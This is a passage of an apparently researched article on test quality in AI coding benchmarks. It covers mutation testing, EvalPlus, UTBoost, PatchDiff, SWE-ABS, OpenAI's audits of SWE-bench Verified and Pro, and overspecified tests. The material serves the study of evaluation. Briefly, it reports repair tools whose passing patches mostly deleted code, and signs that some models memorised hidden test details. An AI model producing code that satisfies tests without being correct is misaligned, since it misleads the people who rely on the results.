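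Coverage wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a test that checks only for a clean exit still runs the program. The final tests covered an average of 79.7% of the lines in a sample of 100 programs, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

Like the check for pseudo-tested functions, the dummy pass rate exposes only the weakest tests. Deleting every test that a dummy passes can also remove useful tests. For example, a dummy for `clamp` that always returned 0 would pass `test_below`, which is the only check of the lower limit.

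### Mutants that break one requirement

Mutation operators change symbols without regard to the program's purpose. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) starts from the requirements instead. It uses 165 of ProgramBench's programs, each with a detailed specification and a large set of reference tests, and has an average of 74 mutants per program.

Each mutant starts from a reference test and the part of the specification it checks. A coding agent changes the program so that it violates that requirement and fails the test. The agent then revises the mutant so that it fails as few other tests as possible. In the finished benchmark, 73% of the mutants fail exactly one reference test, up from 32% before the revisions.

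A program with a median of 679 tests can therefore depend on a single one to catch a particular fault, even though its other tests may run the same code. Egashira and colleagues selected for such mutants, so the 73% isn't an estimate of how often this happens with ordinary mistakes. Still, deleting one troublesome test from a benchmark can leave a fault undetected.

TestSuiteBench measures how well models write tests from a specification alone. Tests written by Claude Opus 5, the best of the six models, killed 55.5% of the mutants, although 96.1% of the tests were valid, meaning the original program passed them. When the model wrote the program from the same specification, its code passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

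Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1% when given the original program to experiment with, so uncertainty about the right output was evidently not what limited it. Many of its tests left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification requires a search command to accept several files, and one mutant ignores all but the first. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one and missed the fault.

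Other faults survived because the assertions were weak. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found a similar gap in a smaller study of three services with 46 deliberate faults. The model built the programs correctly, but its tests caught fewer of the faults than tests from a verifier that started afresh. This is a problem for benchmarks with model-written tests, because a model that can solve the tasks may still write tests that accept wrong solutions.

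### Do mutants resemble a model's mistakes?

A mutation score is useful to a grader only if tests that kill mutants also reject the wrong code that models write. Most of the evidence concerns human mistakes. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google, along with past fixes of serious bugs. They found evidence that mutants are coupled with real faults, meaning that mutation testing would have flagged a surviving mutant in the change that introduced a bug, and a test written to kill that mutant could have prevented the bug.

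Models' mistakes may differ from people's, and there seem to be no direct comparisons between mutants and models' wrong answers. There is reason to expect a mismatch, because a standard mutant is one small edit away from the reference solution, while a model filling in a function writes the whole body and may choose another approach. For example, no single mutation operator applied to the reference solution would add the faulty shortcut for colour values in the earlier version of `clamp`, so a perfect mutation score doesn't show that the tests would catch it.

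An agent fixing an issue can often run the repository's existing tests and correct the mistakes they catch before it submits its patch. The mistakes that remain are the ones those tests miss, so the tests would catch a smaller share of them than of ordinary mutants.

RepoMasterEval offers some indirect evidence on the other side. Wu and colleagues wrote new tests to kill mutants, and those tests also rejected answers from each of the six models in at least one of the two languages. If most of those answers were wrong, the mutants had exposed weaknesses in the original tests that affected the grading of real answers. However, the new tests rejected only a few answers from each model, and nobody knows how many wrong answers still passed.

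Language models can also write the mutants, including ones that no fixed operator would produce. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) reports that further training and examples of similar code bring such mutants closer to real bugs. A model can still produce unrealistic ones. Egashira and colleagues compared mutants made with and without an instruction to change the program's underlying logic. One mutant made without the instruction failed only when it received the exact three website names in the target test, while the mutant made with it for the same test failed with other names too.

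*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) has models look at the existing tests and write faults that those tests should miss. It then runs the mutants that pass the existing tests on EvalPlus, a much larger set of tests for HumanEval and another collection of short Python problems. Any mutant that fails the larger set is not equivalent to the original code and reveals a real gap in the existing tests. The method works well for short, self-contained functions because the larger set already exists, but for most repository functions someone would first have to write one.

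## Wrong code that passes

Mutation testing uses artificial faults to estimate what a test suite would miss. Researchers have also searched code that had already passed for real mistakes. A false pass is incorrect code that the tests accept, like the earlier version of `clamp` that ignores the caller's limits.

Published estimates of what share of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong range from about 1% to 20%. The studies used different tests and different criteria for what counts as wrong.

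### Patches that only deleted code

Program repair tools had this problem before language models did. Such a tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and tries edits until every test passes. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, builds its edits by deleting lines or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

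In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those patches. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every test input, and correct if it removed the defect. GenProg produced plausible patches for 18 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 2.

The drop from 55 to 18 came from faulty grading. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, so a program could print the wrong answer and still pass. The drop from 18 to 2 came from tests that covered too little. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some patches introduced new security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of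 the bugs and correct ones for 3. When they gave GenProg better tests for the bugs it had patched incorrectly, it found no patches.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the effect with two test suites per program in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* The repair tool used one suite to produce patches, and the researchers used the other to judge them. A patch that passed the first suite but failed the second had overfitted to the first. The study used 998 faulty versions of six short C programs from an introductory course. Patches overfitted more when the first suite had lower coverage. The students' own repairs also overfitted, even though the students saw only how many tests had passed.

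These tools could run the tests that decided whether a patch was accepted. A model working on SWE-bench isn't given the fail-to-pass tests, so it can't search for an edit that happens to pass them. The rates from 2015 therefore don't apply to SWE-bench, although the distinction between plausible and correct patches still does.

### EvalPlus and HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration that wrong model-written functions can pass their tests. Its tool, EvalPlus, expanded HumanEval's test suites about 80-fold, to an average of 764 tests per problem. For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and wrote about 30 inputs. A program then made another 1,000 by varying these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

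One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorts them and then converts the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't preserve order. The solution passes HumanEval's own tests because the outputs for those inputs happen to be in the right order. But if both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

| Model | HumanEval | With the EvalPlus tests |
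|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Under stronger tests, GPT-4 failed 20 of the 145 problems it had apparently solved. ChatGPT failed 16 and Phind-CodeLlama only 7, which moved Phind-CodeLlama from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead. With 164 problems, neither gap is large enough to show which model is better, but the weak tests had clearly raised some scores more than others.

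Across 26 models, the largest relative drop was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100, where one false pass in 100 attempts is enough.

Comparing outputs with a reference solution works only if the inputs are valid and the reference is correct. Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote input conditions for 83 of the problems, such as `n > 0`, and discarded inputs that violated them. They also rewrote the reference solutions and found that 18 of the 164 originals were faulty. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, a mistake that HumanEval's tests had not revealed.

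### Code that never runs and results that go unchecked

Wrong code can pass because the tests never run the faulty part. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch for the algebra package SymPy that catches the error type `SympifyError` without defining or importing it. Python looks up that name only if an exception reaches the line. The tests never caused one there, so the patch passed.

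Tests may also run the faulty code without exposing the fault, either because the assertion is too weak or because the inputs never produce a wrong result. The Django password task (django-10973) has the second problem. The only password in the developers' test is already a string, so patches from 25 entries pass even though they omit the `str()` conversion. All 25 fail an added test with a numeric password, including the patch from the entry that was then top of the leaderboard.

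The tests for a task from seaborn, a charting package, have a similar gap. Seaborn's `PolyFit` function fits a curve to points with x and y values, and the task is to make it handle missing data. The developers' test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the remaining lengths differ, so it fails when only x has a missing value. If x and y each had one missing value in different rows, the lengths would match and the function would probably pair x values with the wrong y values without warning.

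Liu, Xia and colleagues' experiments with smaller test suites suggest which cause matters more for short functions. They looked for small subsets of the EvalPlus tests that kept some property of the full set, and graded GPT-4 with each:

| Tests used | Tests per problem | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's own | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Subset with the same branch coverage as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% |
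| Subset that kills the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Subset that rejects the same wrong answers from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full set | 764 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen to keep all of the full set's branch coverage reveal only 2.4 of the 12.2 points by which HumanEval had overrated GPT-4, so most of its undetected mistakes were in code that the tests could already reach. The table also allows a nearly direct comparison of mutants with models' mistakes. Tests that kill every mutant the full set can kill still miss more than half of GPT-4's false passes, whereas tests chosen to reject other models' wrong answers catch most of them. For StarCoder, a weaker model, the tests chosen to kill mutants caught no more false passes than those chosen for coverage.

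### UTBoost

EvalPlus varies the inputs of one function, which doesn't work for an issue whose fix may involve several files. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses GPT-4o to write whole tests for SWE-bench. The model picks the files where a new test might belong, then the function or class, then the lines, and then writes the test. UTBoost runs the new tests on the gold patch and on every agent's patch that had passed. If an agent's patch and the gold patch get different results, two of the researchers inspect the case.

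One study found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for these tasks, and the study's new tests rejected 92 of them (16%). In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection, the study found 23 such tasks, and the new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches (28%).

Some wrong patches passed because SWE-bench's script misread the test log, not because the tests were weak. The script couldn't handle entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected script changed the lists of required tests in 54% of the tasks in Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches in that set. Together with the new tests, it brought the total to 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite.

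The effect on scores was small. The leader on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the entry that had been second. UTBoost can examine only tasks that at least one agent has apparently solved, but those tasks already made up 82% of Verified at the time.

### PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues examined the 877 passing patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified, starting with tests that already existed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed with the fix. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 123 required tests per task.

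Running all the developers' tests rejected 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) and lowered the three agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points. This count excludes flaky tests and tests of coding style. In one rejected patch, the agent had changed how Django encodes session data, and a test in another file showed that the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. A benchmark can catch such errors without new tests, as RepoCod already does for target functions.

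To find mistakes that no existing test reveals, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff. It looks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails, in four steps:

1. Run the repository's tests and record the chains of calls that lead to the functions changed by the agent's patch or the gold patch.
2. Pick up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, preferring those with the shortest chains.
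3. Show a model (GPT-4o-mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for tests that tell them apart. If a test fails under both patches, ask the model to repair it.
4. Run each test 20 times per patch and keep it only if one patch always passes and the other fails at least once.

Such tests exist for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The method seems to work because it targets the difference between a patch and the gold patch. Of 133 patches that other test generators could in principle handle, PatchDiff distinguished 56 from the gold patch. CoverUp, which uses a language model to raise coverage, distinguished none. Pynguin also distinguished none, but it crashed on most of them.

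Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. In one SymPy issue, for example, the program wrongly rejected points with real coordinates as imaginary when a certain option was off. The agent's patch skips the check whenever that option is off, so the patched program also accepts points with imaginary coordinates.

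If 22 in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Adding the 23 patches that only the developers' tests had caught gives 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. The three agents' scores would then be about 6 points too high. Allowing only for sampling error, the share of wrong patches is between roughly 9% and 14%. The undecided cases add much more uncertainty, because the share would be about 31% if all of them were wrong too.

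### SWE-ABS step by step

SWE-ABS (March 2026) has the same first author as UTBoost and goes much further. Yu, Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of each task in SWE-bench Verified:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests, including some for unusual inputs.
2. It reviews its own tests for details copied from the gold patch. In one task, a test demanded the exact wording of an error message, and the revised version looks only for the essential words.
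3. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them.
4. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that have not yet run.
5. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the gold patch, which should be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests.
6. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch.
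7. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If a harmless variant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One issue concerns a file format in which "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, marks a missing value. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The developers' tests use only the first two spellings, so the mutant passes. Fixed mutation operators would be unlikely to produce this fault, though a programmer in a hurry might.

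Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell by 14.6 points.

They also measured how much each stage contributed:

| Tests added | Tasks with at least one rejected patch | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
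| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

About 70% of the drop comes from asking a strong model for more tests. The whole procedure costs about $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for the benchmark.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, SWE-ABS rejected patches in 97 tasks and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark also lists low-coverage tests as a fault.

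### What happened to the ranking

The top entry on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. The second-place entry took the lead despite falling from 77.4% to 65.4%, the eighth-place entry rose to second, and all 30 entries changed places.

Neighbouring entries' scores on this leaderboard are so close that almost any change reorders them. UTBoost's tests lowered the same 30 scores by an average of only 0.7 points, and 24 entries still changed places.

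Yu, Cao and colleagues also regraded 29 models that had all used a simple command-line scaffold, with original scores from 8% to 74.4%. In this group, the best model stayed first and no model moved more than three places. The weak tests therefore make it hard to rank the leading entries, but they don't hide large differences in ability.

The same results show that tests can miss a much larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's. If the SWE-ABS verdicts are correct and every patch that failed the original tests is wrong, then Claude 4.5 Opus, the best of these models, got 42.0% of its tasks wrong. The original tests accepted wrong patches for 16.4% of its tasks, so they missed about 39% of its mistakes. On the same assumptions, Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, got 94.4% of its tasks wrong, and the original tests accepted wrong patches for 2.4%, so they missed less than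 3% of its mistakes.

Part of this contrast arises because the weaker model fails many tasks completely, while the stronger one often gets close to a correct solution. So no single false-pass rate can correct every model's score, and a rate measured on old models is likely to be too low for new ones.

### Why the estimates differ

These are the main estimates for SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Passing patches examined | Share rejected or judged wrong |
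|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, rerun on the top 30 entries | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All the developers' tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and the developers' tests, with differences judged by hand | 877 | about 11% |
| SWE-ABS, ignoring 53 tasks with doubtful tests | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| PatchDiff, counting every difference | 877 | 29.6% |

The figures probably vary mainly because some methods search for mistakes more thoroughly than others. UTBoost generated its tests with GPT-4o, which was given the issue and the developers' tests but neither patch. PatchDiff used an even smaller model but gave it both patches, so it could test the exact place where they differ. SWE-ABS used a much stronger model and gave it the gold patch. A low figure may mean only that the tests missed most of the mistakes.

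The standard of proof matters almost as much. Wang and colleagues count a patch as wrong only when they are certain it is, while SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails its final tests as wrong. PatchDiff's figure is 11% under the stricter standard and nearly 30% under the looser one, so the two studies may differ more in how they count undecided cases than in their judgments of the patches.

The two studies also looked at different patches. Wang and colleagues studied three agents that solved 53 to 62% of the tasks, while the 30 entries in SWE-ABS solved 70 to 79%. If stronger agents' mistakes are harder to catch, SWE-ABS, the later study, should find more false passes per mistake.

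Some headline figures also differ in whether they count tasks or patches. SWE-ABS "strengthened" half of the tasks, but a task counts as strengthened if the new tests reject just one of its passing patches, and each task had 22 on average. So half of the tasks can have weak tests even though only a fifth of the passing patches fail the new ones. The number of tasks also depends on which entries are tested. UTBoost's tests caught at least one patch in 26 tasks with the entries of late 2024, but in only 10 with the top 30 entries a year later.

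### Do the added tests copy the reference solution?

A test written by a model that has seen the gold patch may reject a correct patch just because it differs from the gold one. This is a serious objection to SWE-ABS that step 2 of the method doesn't fully resolve.

In a task from the testing tool pytest, the program crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The gold patch displays the data safely and shortens the text to 42 characters. The issue doesn't specify that limit, and the shortening function allows 240 characters by default. But one of the added tests required the text to be no longer than 42 characters. Another required the text to contain "0x", which appears in the gold patch's output because the patch prints a memory address.

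Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found such tests in 53, and corrected them before calculating the main results. Leaving out those 53 tasks altogether lowers the estimate, but there are still 1,683 rejected patches in 206 tasks and an average drop of 11.2 points.

Some doubt remains about the other 501 rejections, which all come from 45 of the corrected tasks. Those tasks average about 11 rejected patches each, compared with 8 in the 206 tasks that needed no correction. The corrected tests may still be too strict, or these issues may be easier to get wrong.

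Yu, Cao and colleagues describe 53 in 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks and doesn't measure what share of correct patches their tests would reject. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for patches that might be correct, so this exercise doesn't independently check whether the rejections were right.

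Many of the reported errors are nevertheless hard to dispute. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which should appear for users who have permission to add records. One agent's patch shows it only to users who also have permission to change existing records. Another patch, for the documentation tool Sphinx, turns the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is a syntax error.

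### Is every difference an error?

PatchDiff's results show that a difference from the gold patch can be harmless. In two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct, the difference came from an extra change in the gold patch, unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour. Similarly, it would be harmless for a version of `clamp` to return `hi` when `lo` is larger than `hi`. EvalPlus avoids such cases by specifying which inputs are allowed, but nobody has done this for the functions behind SWE-bench's issues.

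One of the 51 undecided patches is for the plotting package Matplotlib, where saving a figure to a file crashes because the figure contains a "canvas" object that can't be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out, so it is missing when someone loads the figure again, whereas with the gold patch it is still available. The only request in the issue is for the crash to stop. A maintainer might well reject the agent's patch, but the text the agent received doesn't settle whether the patch is correct.

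The most convincing false passes violate something the agent could have known, such as a sentence in the issue, the program's existing behaviour or the rules of Python. The Sphinx patch and the SymPy patch that accepts imaginary points clearly do this. The missing `str()` in the Django task is less clear-cut. The patched code crashes on a numeric password, which few developers would want, but the issue as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords. Someone who counts only violations of the written request could reasonably leave those 25 patches out.

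## Correct code that fails

Code can also meet all of a task's requirements and still fail its tests. This is a false failure, the reverse of a false pass. Flaky tests and faulty environments cause some false failures. Others happen on every run because a test is overspecified, meaning it requires a detail that the specification leaves open.

Suppose an issue says that `clamp(5, 10, 0)` should raise an error, since the lower limit is above the upper one. A developer makes the change and adds a test:

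```python
def test_swapped_limits():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="lo must not exceed hi"):
        clamp(5, 10, 0)
```

When a test passes a `match` argument to `pytest.raises`, pytest looks for that text in the error message. If the test expects different wording, code that raises a `ValueError` with the message "lower limit is above upper limit" fails the test even though it resolves the issue.

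### Tests written for one fix

This test works well for the developer who wrote it. It confirms that the fix does what they intended, and anyone who rewords the message later can update the test in the same change. SWE-bench uses such tests to judge fixes by models that can't see the tests. Only one fix existed when the developer wrote the test, so they had no reason to make it accept every valid fix.

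Developers also settle many details after someone files the issue. They usually submit a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the project, and the discussion there can alter what the fix should do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to deprecate the setting. Their test requires a warning whose exact wording emerged only during the pull request discussion, but the model receives just the user's question.

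### Three tasks that reject correct fixes

In pylint-4551, the earlier task about type hints in class diagrams, the user shows a class whose constructor has the argument `a: str = None` and would like the diagram to include `a : String`. One of the developers' test files starts by importing `get_annotation`, the helper function that the issue never mentions:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
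```

A patch without that function fails even if its diagrams are perfect.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover three issues, but the task describes only one. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. In the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. A check for this case would resolve the described issue, but the developers' pull request also fixed two others and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. According to OpenAI, models often implement the described fix correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

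The third task, django-16667, turns on a single return value. In Slak, in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, the ticket behind the task, a user can crash a web page by submitting a date with an enormous year. Django's date widget already had a way of handling impossible dates, which was to catch the error and return the submitted numbers as text:

```python
except ValueError:
    return "%s-%s-%s" % (y or 0, m or 0, d or 0)
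```

An enormous year raises an `OverflowError` instead, which this code doesn't catch. The obvious repair is to change the first line to `except (ValueError, OverflowError):`. The gold patch adds a separate case:

```python
except OverflowError:
    return "0-0-0"
```

The developers' test submits the year 9223372036854775808, month 12 and day 1, and requires the result "0-0-0". With the obvious repair, the widget returns "9223372036854775808-12-1". The ticket describes only the crash, not the expected result.

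*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) examines fifteen systems' patches for this task. Thirteen made the obvious repair, and none of the fifteen passed the test. Gerek and colleagues also had one language model write a checklist of requirements from the issue and the repository, and another compare each patch with it. Nine of the thirteen patches met every requirement. The gold patch scored only 0.77 out of 1, because it departs from the way the widget handles other impossible dates. A model's checklist can be wrong, but here the repository's convention supports the thirteen patches rather than the test.

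### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the tests in the original SWE-bench failed some correct code. In 2024, it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task. In 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks to which any reviewer had a serious objection and took the 500 tasks in Verified from the rest.

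In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many faults had survived this screening. Its researchers picked out 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The counts in this table follow from OpenAI's percentages:

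| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Narrow" tests, which enforce details of the implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| "Wide" tests, which check functionality missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The pylint task is OpenAI's example of a narrow test, and the SymPy task is its example of a wide one.

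The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which make up 27.6% of Verified, so the audit found faults in about 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably much lower, because unfair tests are likely to be concentrated among the tasks that a strong model fails. It may still be above zero, since a model may happen to solve a task every time in the way the tests require, while other correct solutions would fail.

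A model can sometimes pass a task with this kind of fault by guessing the missing detail, and OpenAI found signs that some models had memorized it during training.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). To try to prevent false failures, people had added a list of requirements to each issue and, where the tests depend on new functions or classes, an interface that names them. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the requirements also help a model work out what to build.

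In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286:

- Agents investigated each task several times, with access to the repository and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
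- Five engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the task doesn't state.
- *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
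- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last kind. In a task from the Open Library project, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

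The share of broken tasks includes those with low-coverage tests, which cause false passes rather than false failures. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%. If each task counts once, under its main fault, subtracting these figures from each review's share of broken tasks leaves 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents. The two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks can fail correct code, and differ mainly on how many have low-coverage tests.

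OpenAI said about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it. It didn't name a replacement, but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

### Two models as judges

Expert reviews are expensive to repeat for every benchmark, and false failures are harder to prove than false passes. A single wrong patch that passes exposes a weak test, but a patch that fails may be wrong, and someone has to compare it with the task to find out.

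Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to detect overspecified tests from the text of a task alone. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the specification and the developers' tests, but not the repository or the gold patch. Each model had to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. It then judged whether every reasonable fix by such developers would pass the fail-to-pass tests, on a scale from 1 to 4:

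| Score | Meaning | Does every reasonable fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the specification describes | Yes |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | Yes |
| 3 | The tests insist on one valid choice among several, such as an exact message | No |
| 4 | The tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for instance through a private function or an unmentioned name | No |

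A task counts as flagged if both models give it a 3 or a 4.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be overspecified or fair. The overspecified tasks were 112 that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three reviewers distrusted the tests, and 75 from SWE-bench Pro that other researchers had repaired. The fair tasks were 157 from Verified that all three reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard entries had solved, with patches that differed from one another. Aggarwal and Hu developed the judges' instructions on 40% of these tasks and tested them on the rest, where the judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the fair tasks, so requiring the judges to agree prevented many false alarms.

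The method flags 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Correcting for the measured error rates would change the Verified figure by only about one percentage point. But the validation tasks were all clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. No fair tasks from SWE-bench Pro were available to test the judges on.

The top 30 entries on Verified solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap is still more than 50 points among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers rated as similarly difficult.

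### Regrading 2,186 failed patches

Aggarwal and Hu then tested the judges' verdicts by running code. If a test is too strict, loosening the unjustified requirement should let some of the failed patches pass. They collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks from the top 30 entries. These patches had failed only fail-to-pass tests, so they had broken nothing else that the graders checked.

Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests. It received the judges' reasons and the gold patch, but no agent's patch, and could decline if it thought the tests were fair. A loosened set of tests counted as valid only if it met three conditions:

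1. At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the code before the fix.
2. The gold patch passes.
3. The patches that passed the original tests still pass.

Under the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. One Django task is to restore the HTML attribute `maxlength` to a login form. The original test requires the number 255 in Django's internal data structure. Many patches store the text "255" instead, which produces identical HTML. With a test that checks the HTML, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed.

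But more patches will pass a weaker test whether or not the original was too strict. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and made the same model loosen one requirement in each.

| Tasks | Instructions to the editing model | Failed patches | Share that then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Given the judges' reasons, may decline | 2,186 | 61% |
| 108 flagged | Not given the reasons, may decline | 2,186 | 49% |
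| 79 not flagged | Must loosen something | 417 | 29% |
| 79 not flagged | Not given the reasons, may decline | 417 | 0% |

Loosening can easily admit wrong code, as the 29% pass rate in the control shows. Most of those passes came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches. In four of the five tasks, the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered. On the other 74 control tasks, only 8% of the patches passed after loosening.

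The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the editing model was also one of the two judges. When it made no changes to tests it had already approved, it was partly repeating its earlier judgment. The comparison between 61% and 29% is less affected, because in both cases the model changed the tests and real patches ran against them.

If all 1,331 patches are correct, each of the top 30 entries should gain between 33 and 60 tasks, an average of 8.9 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, since some patches are probably wrong in the part that the loosened tests no longer check. The gains also give a rough value for r, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. The average entry passed 372 tasks and would gain 44. If all 416 solutions are correct, the tests rejected 44 of them, or about 11%.

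The SWE-ABS tests lowered the average score of a similar group of leading entries by 14.6 points. False passes and false failures on Verified therefore seem to be of the same order of magnitude and to partly cancel in the average, though not necessarily for any one model.

### What the repository settles

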